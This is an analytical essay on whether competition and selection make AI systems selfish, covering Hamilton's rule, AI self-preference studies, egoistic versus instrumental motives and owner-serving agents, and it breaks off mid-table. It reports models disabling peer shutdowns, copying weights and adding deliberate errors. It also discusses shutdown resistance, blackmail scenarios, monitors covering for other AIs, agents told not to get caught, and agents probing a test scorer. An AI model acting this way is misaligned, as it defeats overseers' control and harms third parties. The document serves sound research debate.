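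In both of these markets, the most successful model is selfish in the gene's-eye sense, because its features helped it leave more copies than its rivals. But where buyers penalize harm, the harmless model wins. We therefore cannot tell whether average harm rose or fell just from knowing that selection favored the winner.

*Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* distinguishes the total of a trait across a population from its average, and in this example total harm rises while average harm falls. The original three models did three units of harm in total. Where buyers penalize harm, the six copies do four. If the number of models in use had stayed at three, the same market shares would have reduced the total to two. The extra harm therefore comes from growth in the number of models, and selection partly offsets it. People can have good reason to worry about a growing AI industry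 even while selection is making the typical model safer.

We can't tell from the equation which market we are in. That depends on who suffers the harm, who chooses the model, and whether the people choosing have any reason to care about the harm.

Customers who notice that a product harms them have a reason to stop using it, which tends to make the covariance negative. Outsiders lack this direct influence. If a model's harm to them makes no difference to the buyer, the covariance may be close to zero, as in the middle row of the table. If the behavior that harms them also saves the buyer money, as when the model ignores an expensive safety rule, the covariance is likely to be positive.

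Laws can turn a gain from selfish behavior into a loss. Hendrycks gives the example of an agent that breaks the law when it expects to profit. If a fraud brings in $1 million and the authorities catch one such fraud in ten, a $5 million fine makes the expected penalty $500,000, so the fraud is profitable on average. A $20 million fine raises the expected penalty to $2 million, so owners of such agents lose money on average. If owners respond to these costs, the disposition to commit fraud would spread under the smaller fine and decline under the larger one.

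Competition sometimes favors harmful behavior, but not always. In experiments, AI systems have become less honest as they became more successful competitors, while commercial aviation has become much safer despite competition between airlines. Whether harmful AIs leave more copies than harmless ones therefore has to be studied market by market. Calling the winners selfish doesn't settle the question, because in the gene's-eye sense the AIs that leave more copies are selfish whether or not they are harmful.

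## Favoring copies, relatives and successors

A worker bee dies when she stings an intruder to protect the hive. Hendrycks calls her altruistic as an individual, because she gives up her life for others, but selfish as a carrier of information, because her siblings and the queen share much of it and survive to pass it on. This is lineage selfishness, and an AI could show it by sacrificing itself for its copies.

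### Hamilton's rule

By Hamilton's rule, selection favors a costly act of help when

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the fitness that the helper loses, *b* is the fitness that the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

The rule follows from counting copies. Suppose that a proportion *p* of a population carries a trait that makes its carriers help, and that the recipient carries it with probability *q*. Each act of help costs the trait *c* copies, because the helper certainly carries it, and gains it *bq* copies on average. The whole population grows by *b* − *c*. The trait becomes more common only if it gets more than its existing share of that growth, so *bq* − *c* must be greater than *p*(*b* − *c*). Rearranging gives

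$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}\,b > c$$

The fraction on the left is relatedness, *r*, which measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the trait than a random member of the population. If 40% of the population carries the trait and the recipient has a 70% chance of carrying it, *r* is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the recipient's chance is also 40%, *r* is zero. If it is only 10%, *r* is −0.5, and selection can favor harming the recipient even when this reduces the actor's own reproduction, which is how Hamilton explained spite.

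An identical copy certainly carries the trait, so *r* is 1. Suppose an AI agent gives up computing time that would have produced one more copy of itself (*c* = 1), and an identical agent uses the time to produce 1.5 copies on average (*b* = 1.5). Selection favors the sacrifice because *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than *c*. For an unrelated recipient, *r* is 0, so *rb* is 0 however large the benefit, and selection doesn't favor the sacrifice.

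Relatedness therefore depends on how much more alike two systems are than average members of the population, not on how much code they share. Chatbots from two rival companies may have similar architectures and much the same training data, but so do most of their competitors. Features that the whole population shares give no reason to help one member rather than another. The same applies to a model's successor. If a developer retrains a model to remove its habit of flattering users, the new version may keep nearly all of the old one's code and still not count as a relative for that trait, because it is no more likely than the average model to flatter.

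### AIs as one another's kin

Hendrycks expects kin selection, which acts through effects on relatives, to make AIs favor one another. AIs resemble one another far more than they resemble people, so preserving people would do little to spread an AI's own information. He observes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. In his slides, he defines selfish AIs as "egoistic+nepotistic".

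For simplicity, Hendrycks often calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward people. This groups an AI that would sacrifice itself for other AIs with one that would help nobody. The grouping makes sense if the only question is whether people benefit, but the two kinds of AI call for different precautions. If a company uses one AI to monitor another, a monitor with no loyalty to other AIs might report misconduct whenever doing so benefited it, while a loyal one might cover it up.

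Hendrycks also states Hamilton's rule backwards in the paper, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. Dividing the rule by *b* shows that the ratio *c*/*b* must be *less* than *r*. With zero relatedness, his version would favor every costly act of kindness to strangers, because any positive ratio is greater than zero. The correct version favors none, so the correction doesn't undermine his conclusion about people. In the slides, he gets the direction of the inequality right but leaves out the benefit, writing that kin selection fails if the cost outweighs the similarity. With a relatedness of 0.5, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, that version would rule out help that Hamilton's rule favors.

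Even in its correct form, the result rules out only one reason for an AI to help people. Hamilton's *c* is a net cost, so it is negative when help benefits both sides, as the shopping assistant's honesty does. Such help satisfies the rule even when *r* is 0.

The other half of the argument, that AIs will favor AIs in general, is weaker because it rests on overall similarity, which isn't the same as relatedness. Humans share much of their DNA with cows, yet this hasn't made people kind to cows. A general resemblance among AIs is no better a reason to expect them to be kind to one another.

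The argument might still work if people and AIs belonged to a single population, because any AI would then be more likely than the average member of that population to carry a trait found only in AIs. Suppose that 100 people and 100 AIs hold jobs in a growing labor market, and that 40 of the AIs are disposed to help any AI they meet. Each of the 40 helps once, giving up one job and creating five for AIs chosen at random.

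| Group | Jobs before | Cost of helping | Benefit received | Jobs after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIs that help other AIs | 40 | −40 | +80 | 80 |
| AIs that help nobody | 60 | 0 | +120 | 180 |
| People | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The helpers' share of all jobs rises from 20% to 22%, as Hamilton's rule predicts, because relatedness in the mixed population is 0.25 and 0.25 × 5 is greater than 1. But among AIs alone, the helpers' share falls from 40% to 31%, because the other AIs receive the same help but give none. If the process repeats, relatedness falls to about 0.11 and the helpers' share starts to fall in the mixed population too. General goodwill toward AIs therefore leads to its own decline, much as general grooming did among Dawkins's birds. Meanwhile, people's share falls from 50% to 28%, so they have reason to worry about this disposition even if it won't last.

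Help that goes only to other carriers of the trait is more stable. Agents running on the same model might help one another and nobody else. But such loyalty excludes rival AIs as well as people. Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that an agent may do better to compete with agents whose information is unlike its own, and he warns elsewhere of AIs "locked in perpetual conflict". His example of group loyalty is the chimpanzee, which cooperates within its own troop and is vicious toward chimpanzees from other troops.

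Helping relatives benefits a lineage only to the extent that the relatives' gains come from outside it, such as from a competitor's market share or from growth in the market. If customers will pay for exactly 1,000 copies of a model, an agent that helps one copy find work takes that work from another copy, and the lineage gains nothing.

So AIs would need something besides kinship to form a common side against people. Hendrycks suggests that AIs may keep trading favors with one another long after people have nothing left to offer in return, and that groups made up only of AIs may outcompete groups that include people. Either could happen, but both depend on what AIs can do for one another, not on whether they are related. A third possibility is that one model comes to run most of the world's AI agents, in which case loyalty to its lineage would amount to loyalty to AIs in general.

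### Which "self" would an AI favor?

Biologists can usually identify which bee made a sacrifice and which bees gained. With AI, it is often unclear what counts as an individual. *The Pando Problem* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) compares AIs to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also a single organism.

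Kulveit describes several things that could count as an individual AI:

- an instance, which is the AI in one particular conversation
- a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that all its instances share
- a model family, which keeps its name and roughly its character as the developer updates it
- a character or persona, such as a chatbot's usual personality
- all AIs together, as a loose collective with similar training and similar weaknesses

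One set of weights can support many characters, and a developer could probably recreate a character in another model by fine-tuning that model on enough of the character's conversations. In the legal article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that a single agent often combines instances of several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge.

Whether an act is selfish depends on what counts as the self. If an instance shuts down to free computing time for another instance of the same model, it loses and the weights may gain. Kulveit's essay includes a story by ChatGPT 4.5 in which an AI character encourages a user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them. If the plan worked, the character would spread without the weights it started on. That would be disloyalty if the self is the weights, but self-preservation if the self is the character.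 The story isn't evidence that models want to do this, because Kulveit asked for it after giving the model a good deal of material about AI identity.

In an evolutionary argument, the relevant self is whatever people or systems copy. Developers copy a model's weights directly, but rival firms may imitate only its popular character, and companies that build on it may copy only its instructions. Selection could then act on weights, character and instructions at once, with conflicting effects, just as selection on a gene can harm the body that carries it.

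Kulveit also suggests a way for AIs to act together that doesn't depend on favoring kin. A system that predicts how a similarly trained system will act may take that prediction as evidence of how it will act itself. Several such systems could coordinate without communicating, based only on what each expects the others to do. Kulveit compares this to staging a sword fight between your own hands with toothpicks, where you know too much about what each hand will do for a real contest. Such coordination would be a problem for safety schemes that rely on AIs to check one another.

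Overall similarity does matter in this case, because one system's behavior helps predict another's. But similar systems could just as easily expect one another to compete, so similarity doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate, let alone cooperate against people.

### Do models favor their own kind?

Researchers have begun to test whether models favor AI-written text, their own outputs or other AIs. In the best-known study, *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions, then chose which product, paper or film to recommend from pairs of one human text and one AI text. They saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written what.

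| Type of text | GPT-4's version: chosen by models | GPT-4's version: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's version: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's version: chosen by people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models chose AI-written text more often than people did in every case except GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues define the bias as this gap, because if people shared the preference, the AI's text might just be better. They describe the human test as preliminary, since only six human assistants judged each type of text.

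The experiment shows that the models prefer AI-written text, but not why. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether the models recognized the texts as AI-written. They suggest that AI prose may create a halo effect, making whatever it describes seem better. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), a response to critics, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accept that the models may simply be reacting to "stylistic regularities" in AI writing.

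If the models were favoring kin, each should prefer its own text to other models' text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this preference in the same data. He compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose one another's, adjusting for differences in how appealing each model's text was and how readily each model chose AI text. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and one another's 77.5% of the time. For paper abstracts, they chose their own slightly less often than one another's. Over all three types of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

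Żatuchin estimates that the test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point advantage, but it could easily have missed one below about three points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not particularly favor each other's text, though a single pair is weak evidence. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the result bears on its business. His analysis uses public data, so others can check it.

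Other studies have found that models favor their own family. In work by Awuni and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, models never judged their own output but still rated models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. This looks more like nepotism, but related models also tend to write alike, and Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, regardless of its source. When Chen and colleagues rewrote competing answers in a single style, the judges' preference for their own answers fell by a third to a half. Familiar style therefore explains a good part of the effect, though perhaps not all.

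A shared preference for AI prose could still hurt people. Laurito and colleagues worry that sellers and job applicants may have to pay for AI writing help to get past AI assistants, and that AI agents may eventually do business mostly with one another. But a person who uses AI to write a sales pitch would benefit from the same bias, so it favors a style of writing rather than a lineage of AIs.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether language models favor their own names. It covered eight models in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. Most experiments gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write one of two AI names after each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favored itself on 90% of items when the alternative was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. The preference disappeared when the researchers used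 the same model through OpenAI's API, where no standing instruction told it which model it was. Its scores there were 51% and 53%.

When the researchers then told the model that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When they told it that it was one of its rivals, it gave the rival the pleasant words on more than 99% of items. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed in the same direction but less completely. The assigned identity also affected practical judgments. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT or Gemini, it gave a slightly higher rating to a job candidate who had praised that model.

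Whether this counts as favoring kin depends on what we take the model's self to be. GPT-4o was favoring a competitor if its self is its set of weights, but was favoring itself throughout if its self is the persona named in the instructions. Being misled by a false name doesn't rule out kin favoritism, because animals also rely on cues that others can fake, as birds do when they raise young cuckoos. But birds evolved to respond to those cues because feeding the chicks in their nests usually spread their own genes. Lehr and colleagues point out that AI models haven't faced comparable selection. They also argue that the models weren't simply role-playing, since telling them to be neutral barely reduced the effect. The models may instead have picked up the habit from human writing, in which people often speak well of themselves.

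*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by University of California researchers, reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model. The models' tactics included introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes and copying model weights elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

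These explanations make different predictions about what models will protect. If models are averse to harm in general, they should protect people as well. If they act out of solidarity with other AIs, they should protect a competitor's model but not a person. If they are favoring kin, they should protect their own copies more readily than an equally useful model from another company.

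## Wanting one's own good for its own sake

Genes spread, lions kill cubs and bees die for their sisters whether or not any of them cares about anything. In everyday speech, though, selfish people care too much about themselves, and many readers will imagine a selfish AI the same way, as a system that wants to survive or get ahead. Such a system would need an egoistic motive, a desire for one's own good or survival for its own sake.

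### Ultimate and instrumental desires

Philosophers explain "for its own sake" by asking how a desire arises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go there. Her desire to go to the bar is instrumental, because she has it only as a way of getting something else she wants, and she would lose it if she learned that the bar had closed. Not all her desires can be instrumental, or her reasons would run in a circle or go back forever. Desires that don't depend on this means-end reasoning are called ultimate.

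Psychological egoism is the thesis that all of a person's ultimate desires concern only her own good. May's *Psychological Egoism* (2011) gives the example of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning building. A psychological egoist has to say that Pam was ultimately seeking some benefit for herself, perhaps praise or avoiding guilt, whether she knew it or not. The opposing view, psychological altruism, holds only that people sometimes want another person's well-being for its own sake. It accepts that many of their other ultimate desires are self-interested.

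One genuine case of concern for others would refute psychological egoism, but it would not show that anyone is free of egoistic motives. A father can love his children for their own sake and also want to be rich badly enough to cheat his business partner. Darwinian arguments about AI therefore don't depend on a claim as strong as psychological egoism. An AI with many ultimate desires would still be worrying if its desire for its own survival usually outweighed the others.

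An agent without egoistic motives also doesn't have to be kind. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that people who want revenge want someone else to suffer, which is neither a desire for their own good nor a desire for anyone else's. People may also want to preserve great works of art or obey God's commandments as ends in themselves. An AI that ultimately wanted only to prove theorems would be neither an egoist nor an altruist, and it might still take computing power away from a hospital.

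### Selfish conduct without selfish motives, and the reverse

Behavioral selfishness and egoistic motives can each occur without the other:

- A plant grows tall and shades its neighbors, gaining light that they lose. Its growth is selfish in Hamilton's sense, but it has no motives.
- During a famine, a mother steals food from another family to feed her son, whom she loves for his own sake. If he lives and their child dies, she has gained fitness at their expense, though she was not acting for her own good.
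- A man who craves admiration spends his fortune and his best years running an orphanage and never has children. The orphans grow up and have families of their own. His motive is egoistic, but his conduct is altruistic in Hamilton's sense.
- A woman decides not to have children because she would rather spend her money on travel. She is pursuing her own pleasure, but she lowers her own fitness and harms nobody.

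*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich 2006) concludes that evolutionary and psychological altruism are logically independent, so neither can be inferred from the other. Writers on evolution have often confused the two. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Hypocrisy involves hiding one's real motives, so even a proof that all helpful behavior benefits the helper's genes would not show that helpers are hypocrites.

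A desire can be unselfish even if a selfish process produced it. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose 2019 proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, consider a creature that comes to care about others because caring has brought it rewards. They regard learning from rewards as an evolutionarily selfish mechanism, since selection favored it for improving the learner's own fitness, but they still count the resulting concern as a "non-classical" kind of altruism. The same distinction applies to AI models, which developers often train with rewards. If a model ever came to care about its users, the rewards would explain how it got that desire without making the desire a concern for itself.

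### Would selection favor parents who love their children?

Selection might favor some motives over others. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is unlikely to have given humans purely egoistic motives. They focused on parental care because human children need years of help and selection must have done much to make parents willing to give it.

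Sober and Wilson compared three designs for a parent's motives. An altruistic parent wants her children to do well for their own sake. A hedonistic parent wants only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, but feels good when her children do well and bad when they do badly. The third kind of parent has both motives. Selection should favor whichever design was available in ancestral populations, took little energy to build and run, and reliably led parents to help their children. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that the altruistic design was less available or needed more energy, so they based their argument on reliability.

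The hedonistic design depends on a link between believing that a child is in trouble and feeling pain. Sober and Wilson objected that this link will sometimes fail. It also has to produce the right amount of feeling, since the pleasure of seeing a child do well must exceed that of eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replied that fear has the same weaknesses. Selection could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead it gave them fear, which has to be much stronger for a tiger than for stubbing a toe while running away.

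Sober and Wilson also argued that a parent with both motives would be more reliable than one with only hedonistic motives, just as backup systems make a spacecraft more reliable. Stich answers that backups have disadvantages and that organisms often evolve without them. Humans, for example, have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson had not shown that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its disadvantages.

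Their best argument is that a hedonistic parent could learn to stop wanting to help. She helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If she helps and still feels terrible, she may stop believing this and lose her desire to help. An altruistic parent's desire doesn't depend on any such belief. Stich calls this argument powerful and original.

Stich answers that the mind also contains "sub-doxastic states", representations that work like beliefs in some ways but that evidence can hardly change. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, the rules of grammar are an example. A speaker's opinions about the grammar of her own language can be completely mistaken without affecting how she talks. If natural selection led parents to store "helping my child will make me feel better" in this way, disappointing experiences would not dislodge it. The parent's desire to help would be as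 stable as an altruist's, but it would still be instrumental. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open the possibility that parents are egoists.

This reply works better for one kind of hedonism than for another. Stich describes a parent who expects to feel bad later unless she helps. If that expectation is fixed, she will see no alternative to helping. He also describes a parent who already feels bad and expects helping to end the feeling. Even if her expectation is fixed too, she may discover that whisky also ends the feeling, and with less effort. A parent who cared about the child directly would not see whisky as a solution, so selection could still favor her over the hedonist.

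According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Schulz argued in 2018 that selection could favor altruistic desires because they are efficient. Stich argues in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that even if some people are psychological altruists, evolution alone may not explain why.

### Batson's experiment on empathy and escape

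The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to distinguish the two motives experimentally. He reasoned that people who help only to relieve their own distress should choose an easier way to relieve it if they have one, like the parent with the whisky.

In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students watched a recording of a woman called Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The students believed that the video was live and that Elaine was another student, but she was working with the researchers. She looked uncomfortable and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take Elaine's place.

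The researchers varied how easy it was to escape. They told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials. They also varied empathy, by giving students a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to their own or very different. The two explanations of helping make the following predictions:

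| Condition | If empathic people help to end their own distress | If empathy makes people care about Elaine |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Few help | Few help |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | Many help | Many help |
| High empathy, easy escape | Few help | Many help |
| High empathy, difficult escape | Many help | Many help |

The predictions differ only when students feel strong empathy and can easily leave. The results matched the right-hand column, and later experiments with other kinds of need and ways of escaping gave the same pattern. But when the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt strong empathy tended to help only if escape was difficult. This is consistent with the altruistic explanation, because someone can care about Elaine for her own sake and still care more about avoiding severe pain.

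An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't end the distress. Students who felt close to Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her, in which case helping was their only way to feel better. Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could forget the victim. Empathy still led to helping when participants expected to forget fairly easily.

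Batson's experiments make one popular egoistic explanation much less plausible, but they don't prove that people are altruists. Some students may have believed that God would punish them for leaving, and no experimenter can offer an escape from that punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that helpers may also be following a social norm for its own sake, which would be neither egoism nor altruism.

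The experiments also show why motives are hard to infer from behavior. In three of the four conditions, a student who cared about Elaine and a student who cared only about feeling better would have acted alike. Likewise, natural selection can favor one motive over another only if they lead to different behavior or one takes more resources to maintain. A parent who reliably feeds her children leaves descendants whether she does it out of love or to avoid guilt. Similarly, if two AI systems do the same work at the same price, customers have no reason to prefer the one with better motives, and they usually can't tell which one that is.

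### What an egoistic motive would require of an AI

People often explain a chess program's moves by saying that it wants to win. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that this helps predict the moves, but notes that the program has no idea what it is, how it was trained or how it affects the world. Such a program can be selfish only in a figurative sense. A more advanced AI might have "situational awareness", meaning it would understand these facts about itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build such systems, because they would be more powerful.

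On this view, a situationally aware AI is selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. "Unconditional" is best understood here as "ultimate", since the goal must not depend on serving some other goal. It need not be the AI's most important goal. Most people want to go on living for its own sake, but many would still die for their children.

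This test has the advantage of avoiding the question of whether anything can be good or bad for an AI. But it is narrower than the ordinary idea of an egoistic motive. An AI that wanted to accumulate money for itself, and was content for people to delete it afterwards, would fail the test even though its goal was self-interested. The test is also broader in one respect because it includes reproduction, and an AI could want copies of itself to exist without regarding their survival as its own.

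One objection to Boudry and Friederich's view is that a selfish AI, knowing that developers try to remove AIs that show signs of selfishness, could pretend to be docile until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich use this idea of selfishness to reply that the objection risks circularity, because such an AI must already be selfish before it has a reason to pretend. This is right if the AI is protecting itself for its own sake. But an AI with no egoistic motive could also pretend in order to protect some other goal that retraining would remove, such as winning a particular lawsuit.

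### Staying on to finish the task

An AI could resist shutdown for the same kind of reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that, unless designers deliberately prevent it, advanced AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves, because an AI that no longer exists can do little to achieve its goals. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarized the point as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A coffee-fetching robot would want to survive only because it wants to fetch coffee and correctly believes that it can't if someone switches it off.

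This argument doesn't involve natural selection, so it would apply even to the first capable AI, which would have no ancestors or competitors. If the argument is correct, self-preserving behavior in an AI is not by itself evidence for Hendrycks's view that competition produces selfishness.

A simple model shows how the two motives can produce the same behavior and how a test might separate them. Suppose that an AI can prevent its own shutdown, and that it does so if

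$$V(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}) + S > C$$

Here *V* is how much the AI values completing its task, and *p*<sub>on</sub> and *p*<sub>off</sub> are the chances that the task gets done if the AI stays on and if it shuts down. *S* is how much the AI values its survival for its own sake, and *C* is how much value it loses by resisting. In these terms, Boudry and Friederich's test is whether *S* is greater than zero.

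Let *V* be 100, *C* be 20, and the chance of completing the task be 90% if the AI stays on and 20% if it doesn't. For an AI with no egoistic motive, *S* is 0, so the left side is 70 and the AI resists. If *S* is 30, the left side is 100 and the AI also resists, so an observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

Now suppose people promise to give the task to another AI that is just as likely to complete it. Shutdown no longer affects the task, so the first term falls to zero. The AI with no egoistic motive stops resisting, but the one with an *S* of 30 continues. An AI with an *S* of only 10 would also stop, because the downsides of resisting outweigh the value it places on its own survival. The test can therefore miss a weak egoistic motive.

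An AI's refusal to be replaced can make it look egoistic when it isn't. An AI that cares only about its goal may refuse if it doubts the promise that its replacement will have the same goal, or if the replacement will have a different one. If an AI values winning at chess and a developer plans to retrain it to play Go instead, it may resist because the retrained version would no longer try to win at chess.

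Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers the instrumental argument weak and speculative. He points out that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, and argues that a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is poor evidence for this. He and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of itself, so it could not reason about its shutdown however well it played. And the instrumental argument requires only an AI that can foresee the consequences of being switched off and act on them, not one with an ultimate desire for self-preservation.

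### Interpreting self-preserving behavior in language models

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to die. Boudry thinks that when a model appears to deceive or blackmail someone in a test, it is largely continuing a familiar kind of story. He cites AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who observes that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare undying love in a romance.

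Suppose researchers have a model manage a company's email, and the messages reveal a plan to shut the model down. If the model tries to stop the plan, it may want to survive for its own sake, it may be trying to finish its work, or it may be playing the role the scenario suggests. All three explanations are compatible with the model resisting in every run. To tell which was right, the researchers would have to change the scenario and see how the model responded.

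| Change to the scenario | If survival is an ultimate goal | If survival is a means to the task | If the model is continuing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally capable AI with the same goal will take over | It still resists, unless the goal is weak | It stops resisting | It may still resist if the story suggests it |
| The task can be completed only if the model shuts down | It resists if survival matters more than the task | It shuts down | It does whatever suits the story |
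| The facts stay the same, but nothing suggests a story about a rogue AI | It still resists | It still resists if the task is unfinished | It stops resisting |

These predictions depend on the model believing the scenario is real. A situationally aware model might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, so good behavior would not rule out an egoistic motive. A model could also have more than one motive at once.

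Existing experiments give some support to the story explanation. In a self-preference study by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o favored whichever AI it was told it was, even a competitor. Favoring an AI's name is very different from resisting shutdown, but the result suggests that what a model treats as its own interest can depend on the role it is given. An ultimate desire for survival should be more stable, at least if the self is the model's weights.

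The University of California experiments in which models protected one another are harder to interpret. A model that disables another model's shutdown isn't preserving itself, so egoism is not the obvious explanation. The model might have been trying to keep a partner that was useful for its task, or following a familiar story in which machines protect one another. Repeating the experiment with a partner that was no use for the task would help to distinguish between these explanations.

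The behavior could be harmful even if the story explanation is correct. A model that only writes a story about blackmail does no damage, but an agent with access to a real email account could send the threat, and the harm to the recipient would be no smaller because the agent was playing a role.

But the explanation weakens the link to natural selection. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 2026 paper in PNAS warned about AI systems that can evolve, argue that models are already skilled at deception, which makes it harder for people to select the safe ones. Boudry replies that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive models to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with each generation inheriting the tendency. He thinks deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. His reply is convincing about where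 today's deception comes from, but less reassuring about the future, since retraining penalizes only the deception that companies detect.

AIs that show no sign of caring about themselves can also harm people. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organization METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to understand how the software that scored their test worked. That motive is not evidently egoistic.

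## Serving an owner at everyone else's expense

Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of an apartment building and asks it to earn as much as possible. The agent raises each tenant's rent to the most they will pay, makes only the repairs the law requires, and starts eviction proceedings the day after a missed payment. It has no desire for money or its own survival. If the tenants bought the building and asked for low rents and prompt repairs, the same agent would provide those just as efficiently.

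Owner-serving conduct benefits an AI's owner at everyone else's expense. The "owner" is whoever runs the AI, often a company that rents a model from its developer. Service that harms nobody doesn't count. For example, when the agent has a leak fixed early, the landlord saves money and the tenants stay dry.

An egoistic motive would make the agent a worse servant. An AI that wanted to survive might hide an expensive mistake so that the landlord would not replace it. An owner who wants ruthless service therefore has reason to prefer an AI with no interests of its own.

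### An agent told not to get caught

Hendrycks contrasts an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The example shows conduct that serves an owner, although he uses it to explain how AIs become selfish. In his story, less responsible companies choose the weaker wording. Their agent can then break the law while following its instructions, and the company keeps the profit.

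Hendrycks also mentions an agent that may risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". Each version of the instruction calls for a different kind of law enforcement.

| Instruction | When an obedient agent breaks the law | What would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Never break the law | Never | Nothing further |
| Don't get caught | When it expects to escape detection | Better detection |
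| Don't get caught, unless the crime pays for the fine | When it expects to escape detection or to earn at least as much as the fine | Better detection combined with larger fines |

Doubling the fines would make no difference to an agent told just not to get caught, because it considers only the chance of detection. Higher fines could still influence the company's decision whether to give that instruction.

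For the lawbreaking agent to spread through a market, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The agent finds a profitable chance to break the law and takes it.
2. The company keeps the profit.
3. The company uses the money to cut prices or expand, and draws business away from law-abiding competitors.
4. Competitors adopt similar agents or close down.

Liability can interrupt this process at the second step, because compensation and fines can use up the profit. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making AI developers liable for the damage their systems cause, which would give developers a reason not to sell agents that accept such instructions. But if only the developer were liable, the company that gave the instruction could keep its profit. Liability also works poorly against a company with few assets, which can't pay more than it has.

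The chain can break at the third step if customers hear about the crime and leave. But a company may keep all its customers if it harms only outsiders, for instance by secretly dumping waste in a distant river.

Secrecy is an obstacle at the fourth step. Competitors can see that the company is prospering, but the company can hardly tell them why. They might still get the same kind of agent by buying from the same supplier. But then many companies' agents could be committing similar crimes, and an investigator who uncovered one would know where to look for the rest. Hendrycks's prediction is therefore most plausible for crimes that are hard to detect and that harm people other than the company's customers.

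### Training models to win sales, votes and likes

A company can also end up with a more dishonest agent without asking for one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article.

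Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people. Each compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had produced it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems.

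The table gives results for the training that included comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the training made no difference to the model's success.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Problem | Share of messages before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
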